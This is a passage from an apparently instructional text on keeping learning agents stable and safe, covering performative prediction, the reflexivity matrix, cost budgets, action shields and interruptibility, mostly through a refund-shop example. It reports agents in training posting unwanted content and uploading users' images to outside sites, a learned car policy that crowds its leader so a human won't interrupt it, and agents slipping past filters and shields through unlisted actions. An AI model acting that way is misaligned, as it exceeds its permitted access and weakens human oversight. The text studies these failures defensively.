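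7. *Turn the list from the first step into alarms.* Record how often the agent uses each way out at launch, and have somebody investigate when a rate moves. Cursor caught the needless questions by watching how often Composer made an edit. For the shop, the rates to watch are immediate refunds, requests for photographs, transfers to a person, failed tool calls and cases without a rating.

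## Calculating whether several learners will destabilise one another

An agent whose reward passes all these checks can still behave unpredictably alongside other learning agents, because each one's updates prompt the others to adjust. In some groups the adjustments shrink every round until the agents settle, while in others they grow. If an operator can measure how strongly the agents react to one another, a short calculation gives a good idea of which to expect.

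### Models that change their own data

The calculation comes from research on *performative prediction*, in which deploying a model changes the data that its developers next train it on. Juan Perdomo and three colleagues set out the theory in 2020. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) discusses one of the original examples, which can be adapted to the shop. Suppose the shop trains a model to predict what share of claims will be false. When the prediction is above one half, the shop demands photographs and nobody files a false claim. When it is one half or lower, the shop refunds everyone on trust and every claim is false. If the shop retrains only on the latest data each time, the prediction alternates between 0 and 1 and never settles.

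A model is *performatively stable* if no other model would have a lower loss (the error that training minimises) on the data that the deployed model brings about. Retraining then produces the same model. In the shop's case no such model exists, but the shop can still stop the swings by training on its whole history. The predictions then run 0, 1, 0.5, 0.67, 0.5, 0.6, 0.5, 0.57 and approach one half.

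Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining on fresh data alone converges to a unique stable model if

(L × β) / γ < 1

Here L is how far the data can move when the model changes by one unit, and β is how much the slope of the loss can change when the data move by one unit. The curvature γ measures how sharply the loss rises as the model moves away from its best setting. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance from the stable model by at most this ratio. The result doesn't cover the shop's model, because the data there jump from one extreme to the other. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) points out that such jumps are common, since people often act when a prediction crosses a threshold. For example, a doctor might treat every patient above a certain predicted risk.

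### The reflexivity matrix

With several learners, it also matters who affects whom. *The Reflexivity Threshold* (Mahrous and Di Pietro, 2026) extends the 2020 condition to cover this. In its model, each agent deploys a setting, and the settings together determine the data. An agent's *best response* is the setting that would give it the lowest loss on the data that the current settings produce. In each round, all the agents switch to their best responses simultaneously.

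Two numbers describe how agent *i* reacts to agent *j*. The sensitivity aᵢⱼ is the most that the slope of *i*'s loss can change when *j* changes its setting by one unit. The curvature μᵢ is a minimum for how sharply *i*'s loss curves. Dividing one by the other gives an entry of the *reflexivity matrix*:

Γᵢⱼ = aᵢⱼ / μᵢ

At a best response, the slope is zero. If a one-unit change by *j* raises the slope there to 3, and the curvature is 5, agent *i* has to move by 3/5 = 0.6 to bring the slope back to zero. Γᵢⱼ is therefore the furthest that a one-unit change by *j* can shift *i*'s best response. The diagonal entries Γᵢᵢ describe how an agent's own setting affects that agent through the data. With only one agent, the matrix reduces to the single ratio from 2020.

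The matrix's *spectral radius*, the size of its largest eigenvalue, is the long-run factor by which errors grow or shrink when each round multiplies them by the matrix. Mahrous and Di Pietro prove that if this radius is below 1, the agents have exactly one stable combination of settings and reach it from any starting point. Their total loss from being out of step with one another also stays finite, however long they run.

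The proof assumes that every agent's loss is strongly convex in its own setting, which means the loss has a single minimum and curves upwards by at least a fixed amount everywhere. It also assumes that the sensitivities have fixed upper limits and that every agent finds its exact best response, though a further result allows small errors. A language model's loss is not strongly convex in its weights, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply to most current agents. An operator can still apply the same arithmetic to a behaviour that the weights produce, such as the average refund, but only as an approximation for small changes.

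The matrix can show that some groups will settle when an earlier test could not. In 2023 Narang and colleagues combined the agents' sensitivities into one total, which tends to rise with the number of agents. For example, if four agents in a ring each react by 0.6 to the next one only, the older total is 0.6 × √4 = 1.2, which fails the test. The matrix's spectral radius is 0.6, so the group settles.

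A spectral radius above 1 means that the guarantee no longer holds, but it does not show that the group will diverge, as Mahrous and Di Pietro acknowledge. Their negative result is about one specially built family of systems with a spectral radius of 1 + ε, where the right settings depend on a hidden fact and the observations are too noisy for any learner to discover it quickly. Using the constant in the proof, the agents keep losing a fixed amount per round for up to about 0.5/ε rounds, which is 50 rounds at a spectral radius of 1.01 but only two at 1.2. The paper's title calls 1 a threshold, which is accurate for guarantees that cover all such systems, but an operator has to examine a particular system more closely.

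### Two shops settle, three run away

Suppose that competing shops each let an agent learn its refund limit, the largest sum it refunds without asking for a photograph. Customers prefer generous shops, so an agent's best limit rises when a competitor's does. With invented numbers, the shops would be content at $50, and each agent's best response moves by 0.6 of every other shop's deviation from that figure:

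new deviation = 0.6 × (sum of the other shops' deviations)

If two shops both start $10 too high, their deviations go $10, $6, $3.60, $2.16. Each round multiplies them by 0.6, so after ten rounds each shop is about six cents too high. Adding a third shop that also starts $10 too high makes the deviations grow, even with no change to the existing agents or their rewards. Each agent now reacts to two others, so a deviation of $10 becomes 0.6 × $20 = $12, then $14.40, then $17.28. Each round multiplies the deviations by 1.2, and 1.2¹⁰ ≈ 6.2, so after ten rounds each shop is about $62 too high.

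For *n* such agents, the factor is 0.6 × (*n* − 1). Eleven agents would settle only if each reacted to each of the others by less than 0.1. The starting prices matter little, because even if only one of the three shops begins $10 too high, the average deviation of $3.33 still grows by 20% a round. At Cursor's pace of a new version every five hours, ten rounds would take about two days.

Suppose the third shop instead lowers its limit when its competitors become more generous, to appeal to customers who want low prices. The reflexivity matrix and its spectral radius of 1.2 are unchanged, because the matrix contains only the size of each reaction and not its direction. But the actual deviations shrink by about 15% a round on average, so the group settles even though a spectral radius above 1 doesn't guarantee that it will.

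A figure just below 1 isn't very comforting either, because errors shrink slowly. At 0.6, they fall a thousandfold in 14 rounds, but at 0.95 this takes 135 rounds, by which time the agents' tasks may have changed. If imperfect retraining also adds a small error every round, the errors can build up to about 2.5 times the size of that error at 0.6, and 20 times at 0.95.

Errors can also grow for a while before they shrink. Suppose that in each round, agent A's error becomes half its previous error plus five times agent B's previous error, while B doesn't react to A and its error halves. The spectral radius is 0.5, so the errors eventually die out. But if B starts one unit off and A starts with no error, A is 5 units off after the first round, still 5 after the second and 3.75 after the third. Mahrous and Di Pietro found the same temporary growth in a simulation of 100 agents whose influence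 ran in one direction. An operator who needs a refund limit to stay below some figure has to check the highest value it reaches as well as where it settles.

### Smaller and staggered updates

The obvious response to instability is to make each update smaller. If an agent moves only a share *s* of the way to its best response, a pattern of errors that full updates would multiply by λ is multiplied instead by

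1 − s + sλ

For the three shops with half-size updates, this gives a factor of 0.5 + 0.5 × 1.2 = 1.1. The limits still diverge, but more slowly, and after ten rounds they are about 2.6 times as far off as they were at the start. No positive value of *s* brings the factor below 1, because a step of any size moves the limits in the wrong direction.

Smaller updates help when agents overreact to one another and swing back and forth. Suppose that three agents pass difficult cases to the same team of people. When the others send more cases, waiting times rise, so each agent's best response is to send fewer, by 0.6 of each other agent's increase. If all three send ten extra cases a day, each then cuts back to twelve below normal, finds the team idle, and sends about fourteen extra. Each round multiplies the swing by −1.2, so it keeps growing. If each agent moves only halfway to its best response,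 the factor becomes 0.5 − 0.5 × 1.2 = −0.1, and the swings almost vanish in one round. Differences between the agents, where one sends too many cases and another too few, fade more slowly than before, by a factor of 0.8 per round instead of 0.6. They are now the slowest error to fade, but only 11% of them remains after ten rounds.

Another option is to stagger the updates, so that each agent retrains after seeing the previous one's new version. The table compares the three schedules for both examples. The last column covers a full cycle, in which each agent updates once.

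| | All at once, full size | All at once, half size | One after another, full size |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Refund limits (each agent follows the others) | 1.2 | 1.1 | 1.45 |
| Shared review team (each agent does the opposite) | 1.2, switching direction | 0.8 | 0.46 |

Staggering works well for the review team, because the second agent sees that the first has already cut back. But it makes the refund limits escalate faster per cycle, because the second shop responds to a first shop that has already raised its limit again. Both examples have the same reflexivity matrix, so an operator also needs to know the direction of each reaction to choose a remedy.

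To stabilise the refund limits, the operator has to weaken the reactions themselves. Mahrous and Di Pietro suggest penalising moves away from a fixed reference setting. A penalty of strength *p* changes each entry to aᵢⱼ / (μᵢ + p). In the example with a sensitivity of 3 and a curvature of 5, a penalty of 2.5 reduces the entry from 0.6 to 3/7.5 = 0.4, and the factor for three agents falls to 0.8. The penalty also changes where the agents settle. If all the shops use $40 as the reference, they settle at about $33, because each one also follows the others down.

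The operator could also freeze one of the three agents, which leaves two learners and a factor of 0.6. It should first check the version it plans to freeze, because if that shop's limit stays $10 too high, the other two shops' limits will each settle $15 too high.

### Fast learning and chaos

Growing swings need not follow a regular pattern. *Multi-agent Performative Prediction* (Piliouras and Yu, 2022) studies agents that all predict the same outcome and, by acting on their predictions, push the outcome away from what they predicted. In its example, hedge funds forecast a market price and move it with their trades. Each agent has an influence, such as a fund's capital, and L is the sum of these influences. Each agent also has a learning rate η, which sets the size of its updates.

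Piliouras and Yu proved that, under some technical conditions, agents with small enough learning rates converge to a stable point, which in this model is also the best one. They also proved that for any fixed learning rate, the system can become chaotic when total influence exceeds a certain level. In the form of chaos they use, two paths repeatedly come arbitrarily close and then separate again, so a tiny error in measuring the present state makes a long-range forecast useless.

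Their simulation shows how this happens. Each agent divides its trust between two inputs, and *p* is the share it gives the first. The stable value is 0.7, and each round replaces *p* with

p / (p + (1 − p) × e^(α(p − 0.7))), where α = 20η(1 + L)

With η = 0.05 and L = 14, α is 15. Starting from 0.2, the share jumps to 0.998, then 0.84, 0.39 and 0.98, and keeps moving without settling. Close to 0.7, each round multiplies a small error by 1 − 0.21α, which here is −2.15. This is the same overreaction as in the review team, and smaller updates fix it here too. At a learning rate of 0.03, the factor is −0.89 and small errors die out. But if more agents join and raise L from 14 to 20, the factor at the same learning rate becomes −1.65, and small errors grow again.

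The proof of chaos covers only linear regression with two inputs and identical learning rates, and nobody has shown that groups of language-model agents behave this way. In the model, instability depends on the agents' total influence rather than their number, so a newcomer that only takes business from the others leaves L unchanged. Still, a learning rate tested with five agents may not be safe with fifty.

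### Measuring the reactions

Someone who runs all the agents can estimate the reactions by changing one agent at a time. In the refund example, the operator pauses learning everywhere, raises one shop's limit by $10 and collects data. The operator then trains a test copy of every agent on that data, without releasing the copies. If another shop's copy chooses a limit $6 higher than a copy of the same agent trained on ordinary data, its reaction is 6/10 = 0.6. Each trial gives one column of the matrix, so three agents need three trials, plus a period of ordinary data for comparison. The operator should repeat the trials with a larger increase and with a reduction, since reactions may not be proportional to the change.

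The timing should be random. Past records alone can mislead, because a shared event such as the Christmas rush may change two agents at once and make it look as if one is reacting to the other. Mahrous and Di Pietro therefore treat the estimate as a causal question. Each entry describes what agent *i* would do if *j* had acted differently, which ordinary operation doesn't reveal.

Once the matrix is complete, any numerical software can find its eigenvalues. The operator can also do a quick check by hand, because the spectral radius is less than 1 if the sizes of the reactions in each row add up to less than 1. The operator should do the full calculation twice, once with the signs and once without. The signed matrix predicts what will happen near the current settings and helps in choosing a remedy. The unsigned matrix gives a more cautious figure, but it is still an estimate, because the theorem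 applies to the largest possible reactions and a trial measures only typical ones.

Measurement error can easily make the result inconclusive. Suppose three agents each seem to react by 0.45 to each of the others, but the true figure could be from 0.35 to 0.55. The factor is then between 0.7 and 1.1, and the operator doesn't know whether the agents will settle. Mahrous and Di Pietro tested their theory only on artificial matrices and leave to future work whether measured values predict real instability. The calculation also leaves out imitation among agents, which can tip a group.

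The problem is much harder when the agents belong to different companies, because an operator can't freeze a competitor's agent, change its settings or train copies of it, and often doesn't know when it updates. But the operator can change its own agent and watch how the others respond. In the three-shop example, suppose one shop holds its limit $10 too high until the other two settle, each at $15 too high. It then trains a test copy of its agent on the new data, and the copy chooses a limit 0.6 × (15 + 15) = $18 too high. Because $18 is more than the original $10, the loop amplifies changes, and the shop should not let its agent adopt the new limit. This test costs money, and it only works if the competitors' agents settle and nothing else changes in the meantime.

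### Guarantees that need no measurements

Some recent results require no measurement. In their paper on online algorithms, Farina and Perdomo study learning methods with *no regret*, meaning that a method's average loss over time approaches that of the best single fixed setting, judged afterwards on the data that actually arrived. Several common methods qualify under suitable conditions, including gradient descent with shrinking steps and retraining on the whole history. Farina and Perdomo prove that a random mixture of all the versions such a method has produced is performatively stable, however the data react. The same holds when several agents all learn without regret, regardless of how many there are or how strong their influence is.

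This theorem is strong, but it covers only the mixture. The latest version, which users normally get, may still be swinging. To use the mixture, an operator would have to keep every old version and choose one at random for each case. With several agents, all of them would have to use versions from the same round, which competing companies are unlikely to arrange. Reducing the error can also take a very long time. For convex losses, the remaining error falls in proportion to 1/√T after T releases. If the constants are about 1, reaching an error of 0.01 takes 10,000 releases, or nearly six years at one every five hours.

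For a single learner, Farina and Perdomo's paper on minimal deployments considerably reduces the number of releases needed. They note that a large platform may collect hundreds of thousands of data points a day but release a new model only a few dozen times a year. Their method needs a number of releases roughly proportional to *d* × log(1/ε), where *d* is the number of adjustable parameters and ε is the remaining error, and they prove that no method can do much better when ε is small. For a shop with three adjustable settings and an error of 0.01, the formula gives about 14 releases, ignoring constants. For a language model with 4 billion weights it gives billions, so the method suits an operator that adjusts a few settings around a fixed model.

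Agents that act over many steps raise a further difficulty, because their actions affect which situations they meet next. Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic (2022), in *Performative Reinforcement Learning*, showed that repeated retraining can still reach a stable policy if the environment doesn't react too strongly. Mandal (2026), in *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning*, found that any number of agents can reach *local* stability with no assumptions about how the environment reacts, but that *global* stability can be unattainable. A mixture of policies is locally stable if no small change would improve it, and globally stable if no other policy would do better.

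Mandal's two-player example shows how large the difference can be. One agent must complete a series of steps, choosing between two actions at each. A rival picks one of the two actions at random, with equal chances, to be the safe one at every step. Suppose there are ten steps and the other action succeeds half the time. An agent that picks at random succeeds in 75% of steps but completes the series in only 5.6% of attempts. Changing its choice at any one step gains nothing, because each action is safe half the time. But if it chose the same action at all ten steps, it would complete the series about 50% of the time. A learner that tests only small changes can therefore stay at 5.6% and look stable.

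Agents with a common reward are in a better position because they form a *potential game*, in which a single quantity rises whenever any agent improves its own result by changing its policy. Sahitaj, Sasnauskas and colleagues (2025) showed in *Independent Learning in Performative Markov Potential Games* that agents learning separately in such games come close to a stable outcome, with an extra error that depends on how strongly the environment reacts. Mandal obtained a similar result for global stability. These results could apply to the shop's sorting and answering agents, but generally not to its contest with the customers' claims agents.

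### Stable but harmful outcomes

A stable outcome is one that no agent would leave by retraining, but it may not be good for anyone. Suppose the three shops can only set limits between $0 and $100. If all three limits are at $100, each agent's best response would be $110, so it stays at the maximum. Limits of $0 are stable for the same reason. The shops would prefer $50, which is also stable, but any shared error pushes them away from it towards one of the extremes. An operator who sees three steady limits at $100 might conclude that learning has finished successfully.

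Farina and Perdomo cite earlier work showing that the stable solution can have the highest loss of any available solution. Retraining can't reveal this, because it compares models on data shaped by the current model. A better model might lead to quite different data, which nobody would see until someone deployed that model. In *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning*, Chen and Huang (2025) similarly criticise earlier work on reinforcement learning for settling for stable policies that are not optimal.

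Agents can all do well by their own rewards while harming people the calculation leaves out, as when customers pay the high prices that pricing agents have settled on. A low spectral radius makes this harder to notice, because the agents reach the outcome quickly and return to it after a disturbance. The operator therefore has to measure the effect on customers separately, and try different settings to find out whether a better outcome exists.

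## Setting limits that learning cannot change

Even with a well-designed reward and a stable group of agents, an agent can still take a single harmful action. It may refund a $4,000 false claim while it is still learning a good policy, and its later improvement won't recover the money. Operators therefore add limits that stay in place whatever the agent learns. They can set a budget for average harm, block particular actions with a shield, or let people interrupt the agent.

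### Exploration in live use

*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) defines exploration as trying new actions to gather information, and exploitation as using the best-known actions to earn reward. A bad experiment in a simulation only wastes computing time, but in live use it affects real people. The shop's agent, for example, can only find out whether glassware needs a photograph by skipping the photograph for some real claims. Language-model agents also explore without anyone planning it, because they choose their words partly at random and may handle the same request differently each time.

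*OnSlicing* (Liu, Choi and Han, 2021) measured the damage a learning agent did while it learned to manage a small mobile network in a laboratory. The network's capacity was divided into "slices", virtual networks each with a promised quality of service for one customer. A standard learning agent with a fixed penalty for broken promises at times had a violation rate above 30% while it learned, whereas a simple rule-based controller had no violations. The agent also used more capacity than the controller for about its first 20,000 decisions, which take 28 hours at the laboratory's pace of one every five seconds. Real networks usually change their settings at most once every 15 minutes, so 20,000 decisions would take about seven months or longer.

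This problem is worse when several agents are learning together. If ten agents each try something unusual in 5% of their steps, at least one of them is experimenting in about 40% of steps (1 − 0.95¹⁰), and the others learn from the results. For example, if a customer's claims agent receives one experimental refund on a false claim, it has a reason to file more false claims.

Training before release can also affect the outside world if the agents have access to real services. In September 2026 OpenAI paused training of its latest models for the second time in three months. The first pause followed a July cyberattack on the AI company Hugging Face that involved OpenAI's agents. Financial Express reports that before the second pause OpenAI had contacted dozens of organisations whose websites its agents might have used inappropriately. Some agents had posted unwanted material that the sites'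 owners had to remove. In at least 53 cases, an agent had uploaded a ChatGPT user's image to an outside image-hosting site.

Much of the activity was less serious. OpenAI's spokesperson described most of it as routine research on public pages, and the US Securities and Exchange Commission said agents had accessed no non-public information on its site. But the wikis' owners still had to clean up after a training run they had no part in. OpenAI said it would resume only once it was confident in additional safeguards. In effect, this requires a safety argument for the training run as well as the finished model.

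### A budget for average harm

*Constrained learning* gives the agent a cost as well as a reward. The agent maximises its expected reward on the condition that its expected cost stays within a budget *d*:

maximise E[r] subject to E[c] ≤ d

Here *r* is the reward and *c* the cost of a decision, averaged over some period. The usual method turns the cost into a penalty, so that the agent maximises r − λc. The number λ, called a *Lagrange multiplier*, is a price on harm. After each round of learning, the trainer adjusts it:

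λ ← max(0, λ + step × (average cost − d))

The penalty rises while the agent is over budget and falls while it is under, so designers don't have to guess the right penalty in advance. The fixed penalty in the network test went wrong because it relied on such a guess.

The shop can use this to limit how often it pays a false claim. With the rewards from the earlier example and 10% of claims false, an immediate refund earns 0.7 on average and a request for a photograph earns 0.4. Suppose photographs expose every false claim and the operator wants to pay false claims in at most 5% of cases. An immediate refund is then worth 0.7 − 0.1λ, so the agent should prefer photographs once λ exceeds 3. With a step of 8 and λ starting at 0, each round of immediate refunds raises λ by 8 × (0.10 − 0.05) = 0.4. After eight rounds λ is 3.2 and the agent switches to photographs. It then pays no false claims,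 so λ falls to 2.8 and the agent switches back. From then on it alternates between the two, and it pays false claims in exactly 5% of cases on average.

The agent was at twice its budget for the first eight rounds because λ responds only to past harm. After that, it met the budget on average but exceeded it in every second round. A smaller step or a policy that mixes the two actions would smooth the swings, but the limit would still apply only to the average.

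In the mobile network, Liu and colleagues measured the shortfall in each 15-minute period as the share of the promised performance that was missing. A video service that delivered 20 frames a second instead of 30 had a shortfall of 0.33. The budget was 5% over a day of 96 periods, or 4.8 in total. A service could therefore fail completely for an hour, a shortfall of 4, and still be within budget. A budget can also allow harm to fall on one group of people. A budget of 1% harmful answers in 10,000 conversations allows 100, and all 100 could go to the same vulnerable group.

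Liu and colleagues reduced violations by adding a fallback to the rule-based controller. Each slice had its own learning agent, which first learned to imitate that controller and then improved on it. During each simulated day, the system added the cost so far, the predicted cost of using the rule-based controller for the rest of the day, and a margin for error in that prediction. If the total reached 4.8, the rule-based controller took over until the day ended. The table shows averages over the whole learning period.

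| Version | Capacity used | Violation rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full system | 29.07% | 0.06% |
| Switches to the rules only once the budget is spent | 30.81% | 0.33% |
| Never switches to the rules | 29.64% | 2.94% |
| Full system with very inaccurate cost predictions | 52.91% | 1.03% |

Switching early prevented nearly all the violations without using more capacity, but it depended on a good prediction. When the researchers added large random errors to the prediction, the system used about as much capacity as the rules alone (52%) and still had some violations. After learning, the full system used 20% of capacity and had no violations in testing.

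The three agents also shared limited capacity and could together request more than was available. Cutting every request to fit led to a violation rate of 3.66%. Liu and colleagues instead gave each resource a price that rose when the agents requested too much of it, and each agent revised its request in response. This took fewer than two exchanges on average and reduced violations to zero.

The test used real base stations but only three real phones, in a shielded box, with traffic modelled on Italian records. This makes it stronger evidence than a pure simulation but weaker than a trial on a commercial network. Such trials remain rare. *From Data to Deployment* (2026), a review of machine learning in mobile networks, found that much of the evaluation of reinforcement learning in these networks is still simulated or offline.

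### Checking every action with a shield

A *shield* is a fixed component that blocks or replaces actions outside a permitted set, whatever the policy has learned. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) proposed computing a shield automatically from a specification written in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what must always or never happen. This also requires a model of how actions change the situation.

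For example, a cart moves along a track towards a wall and can change its speed by one square per step. The specification is that it never hits the wall. The computation starts with every situation in which the cart hasn't crashed. It then repeatedly removes situations in which every available action leads to a crash or to a situation already removed, until no more can be removed. A cart right next to the wall at a speed of two is removed in the first round, because it moves one more square even with full braking. The permitted actions are those that keep the cart inside the remaining set. With two free squares ahead and a speed of two, the cart has to brake, although keeping its speed wouldn't cause a crash in this step.

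The shield can act before or after the policy chooses an action, and *Learned Shields for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, by Melcer, Amato and Tripakis, describes both methods. Before the choice, the shield sets the probability of each forbidden action to zero and scales up the rest. If the shop's policy would refund with probability 60%, ask for a photograph with 30% and transfer the case with 10%, forbidding the refund raises the other two to 75% and 25%. After the choice, the shield blocks a forbidden action and the agent receives negative feedback. If the shield also substitutes another action, the operator should record which action ran. Otherwise the trainer may credit the refund with a reward that came from asking for a photograph.

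For a language-model agent, the shield belongs in the software that carries out tool calls. An instruction in the prompt isn't a shield, because whether the agent follows it still depends on the policy. A check in the software works the same way whether learning has changed the agent's weights or its memory.

### Two robots at a doorway

Shields that work for each agent alone can fail when the agents meet. Suppose two robots stand on opposite sides of a doorway wide enough for one. An engineer computes a shield for each robot separately, and since the doorway is empty, each shield lets its robot go or wait. If both robots go, they collide, although each followed its shield.

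Early tests could easily miss this. If each robot at first goes in 10% of its turns, independently of the other, both go at once in 1% of turns. If both then learn that speed earns reward and go in 90% of their turns, both go at once in 81%. A shield therefore has to account for everything the other agent is permitted to do, including things it doesn't do yet.

A *centralised* shield checks the two robots' intended actions together. It allows three of the four combinations and blocks only the one in which both go. If its model is right, it guarantees that the robots never collide, even while they are learning. Its drawback is the number of combinations it must cover, which reaches a million for six agents with ten actions each. *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (ElSayed-Aly, Ehlers and colleagues, 2021) compared this design with *factored* shields, each of which covers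 only the agents in one part of the environment, such as a single doorway. In the paper's experiments, both designs kept the agents safe during learning without making the learned policies worse, and the factored design coped better with more agents. *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (2024) describes later work in which the shields of nearby agents merge when they meet, which reduces communication.

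With *decentralised* shields, each robot has its own set of permitted actions and chooses from it without consulting the other. Melcer and colleagues state that, for this to be safe, every combination of actions the agents could pick from their own sets must be safe. At the doorway, if A may go, then B's only permitted action is to wait. The two sets allow at most two of the three safe combinations, so B sometimes waits even when A isn't moving. A shared rule could alternate priority between the robots. The guarantee against collisions is as strong as with a centralised shield, but the robots lose some time.

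The condition is very restrictive when B belongs to another company and follows no common rule. B might go at any moment, so a shield that guarantees no collision has to keep A waiting forever. The operators have to agree on a rule or accept some risk of collision.

*Probabilistic* shields accept some risk by design. Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, introduced them for decisions with uncertain results. Chatterji and Acar (2024), in *Analyzing Probabilistic Logic Shields for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, studied a version that makes each action less likely in proportion to its danger:

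new probability of a = old probability of a × P(safe | a) / P(safe)

where P(safe) is the policy's overall chance of acting safely. Suppose the shop's agent refunds immediately with probability 80%, which is safe nine times in ten, and otherwise asks for a photograph, which is always safe. P(safe) is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 = 0.92. The shield lowers the probability of a refund to 0.72 / 0.92, or about 78%, and the chance of an unsafe result falls only from 8% to 7.8%.

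That is consistent with Chatterji and Acar's proof that the shielded policy is at least as safe in expectation as the original. They note that individual steps can still be unsafe. They also measure safety separately for each agent, using that agent's own shield, so two robots whose shields both rate "go" as perfectly safe would still collide. In their experiments with small games, shielding only some of the agents could make the whole group considerably safer. This matters to an operator that can't put a shield on a competitor's agent.

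Melcer and colleagues learned the shields from observed violations instead of using a model and specification. This significantly reduced violations but did not rule them out, because an unsafe action has to occur before the shield can learn to block it. A learned shield also keeps changing during training, which adds another source of non-stationarity for the agents. An operator that needs a fixed limit would have to stop the shield's learning and test it before relying on it.

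### A live test on a motorway

The best field evidence comes from traffic control. *Real-World Deployment and Assessment of a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning-Based Variable Speed Limit* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial in which 67 agents controlled the electronic speed signs on 17 miles of Interstate 24 near Nashville. The researchers trained the agents' shared policy in simulation and reported no further learning once it was running on the road. The trial therefore shows how fixed limits work on a learned policy in real traffic, but not how they work while the policy is changing.

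Every 30 seconds, each agent chooses a speed limit between 30 and 70 mph for its sign. Where traffic is slowing, American rules allow a drop of at most 10 mph from one sign to the next, so whether one sign's limit is acceptable depends on its neighbour's. The agents therefore choose in order, starting with the sign furthest along the road. Each agent receives the limit chosen for the next sign ahead, and a mask removes any option more than 10 mph above it. Three further guards then adjust the chosen limits. One keeps them close to the actual speed of traffic, another applies the legal maximum for each stretch, and the third removes isolated high limits between two lower ones.

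The researchers report that the policy's choices went through unchanged up to 98% of the time in 34 million decisions over six months, excluding signs where the legal maximum is below 70 mph. With all signs included, the figure was 81% westbound and 87% eastbound. The guards intervened most often when traffic was heaviest. Even without the low-limit signs, they changed 7% of westbound and 13.5% of eastbound decisions at peak hours. None of these figures counts the mask, so the limits affected a larger share of decisions than this suggests. The low-limit signs are a good argument for fixed limits, because all the agents had trained as if 70 mph were legal everywhere, and a one-line rule corrected them each time.

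The learned policy's main job was to warn of slow traffic ahead, and it did so in 88.6% of cases, compared with 74.4% for the earlier rule-based policy, with about the same rate of false warnings. Its effect on crashes is much less clear. Zhang and colleagues claim a 26% reduction in their summary, but their detailed figures show that crashes fell by 14% when the signs were showing reduced limits and rose by 12% when they weren't. The 26% appears to be the difference between the two. Total crashes hardly changed (42.0 a month before and 42.3 after), while traffic grew by 6.6%. The "after" period also includes months in which the old rules controlled the signs, so the learned policy's contribution can't be determined from these figures.

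### Stopping agents without teaching them to avoid it

People also need to be able to stop an agent in situations that no rule covers. A stop button is easy to install, but a learning agent may learn to avoid it, because being interrupted usually reduces its reward.

*Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) gives an example with two self-driving cars on a narrow road, with Adam in the front car and Bob in the one behind. Both cars earn reward for speed and lose some for driving too close to the car ahead. Adam sometimes takes over and brakes, which slows both cars, but he is afraid to brake when Bob's car is close behind him. Bob's car therefore learns to follow too closely, because the penalty for doing so is smaller than the reward it would lose by being slowed down. When Adam later needs to brake for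 snow, he doesn't dare to. Bob's car learned this behavior from the interruptions of Adam's car, although it was never interrupted itself.

For a single agent, Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong had defined safe interruptibility in 2016 as learning a policy that would be the best one if no further interruptions occurred. That definition doesn't carry over to several learners, because the best policy for each depends on the others. El Mhamdi and colleagues instead set two conditions:

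1. Interruptions must not stop the agents from exploring. Every action still has to occur again and again in every situation, even as the agents become almost certain to obey an interruption. The agents' rate of exploration therefore has to fall very slowly.
2. Given the situation and the action taken, what an agent learns from a step must not depend on how likely interruptions are.

Agents that can see one another's actions meet both conditions if they explore enough and use a suitable update rule, such as that of Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action. The closely related method SARSA is unsuitable, at least in its usual form, because its update includes the agent's actual next action, which an interruption may have determined.

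When agents see only their own actions, interrupting one can change what another learns, even in a very simple game. Suppose two agents earn 1 when they choose the same option and 0 otherwise. The second agent favours option 1 and picks option 0 only in the 10% of rounds that come from exploring. Then an operator starts forcing it to choose option 1 in 90% of rounds. The second agent now picks option 0 in only 1% of rounds, so the first agent, which doesn't know about the interruptions, learns that option 0 is worth 0.01 instead of 0.1.

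The remedy is to tell every agent when any of them is interrupted and to leave that step out of everyone's training. This discards a lot of data when there are many agents. If people independently interrupt each of 20 agents in 5% of steps, only 36% of steps remain (0.95²⁰). The proof also requires that the decision to interrupt doesn't depend on how the step turns out. If a supervisor removes only the steps that end badly, the agents never learn that those actions are bad. Cursor made a similar mistake when it discarded Composer's broken tool calls. An operator should therefore keep bad outcomes in the training data and discard only steps in which a person took control before the outcome.

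El Mhamdi and colleagues proved their results for agents that store values in a lookup table and can see the whole situation. They left neural networks to later work, so their conditions are a useful guide for language-model agents but don't guarantee anything. Interruptions can still favour one stable outcome over another by making some situations more common. Experience memory needs the same treatment as the training data, because a note such as "supervisors stop long jobs, so split them up" would pass on the lesson that the trainer had removed. When the agents belong to different companies, the remedy works only if each company tells the other when it has interrupted an agent.

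### What limits cost and what they miss

Safety limits reduce performance by widely varying amounts. In the mobile network, the method that prevented violations used 20.2% of capacity, compared with 18.2% for the method that cut requests to fit. On Interstate 24, the signs must show the same speed limit in every lane. When the researchers replayed detailed traffic data, separate speed limits for each lane raised the share of correct warnings from 94.0% to 96.1%, with slightly more false warnings. The rule that posted speed limits must stay close to actual speeds also excludes some designs for dissolving traffic jams, but drivers find it easier to understand. Safety limits can also slow learning, because the agent gets no experience of its own while a fallback is in control. An agent trained behind a shield may never have tried the actions that the shield blocks, so removing the shield later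 would be dangerous.

A more serious weakness is that a shield enforces only the rules somebody wrote down. Suppose the shop's shield stops the agent from refunding more than $500 a day without photographs. The agent can still send replacement goods or issue store credit, and if customers rate these as highly as refunds, the reward will push it towards them. The simulated booking agent that Williams and colleagues trained got round its filter in much the same way. It is also easy to write too narrow a rule. In the case of OpenAI's image uploads, the users had agreed to the use of their data for training, so a rule that checked only for that consent would have allowed the uploads.

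Speed signs are an easy case because each has only five settings and traffic engineers have spent decades working out the rules. A customer service agent can write anything, so its operator can't list every harmful sentence. The operator can still list the few tools that move money or data and the conditions for using each one. Any action not on the list should go to a person by default.

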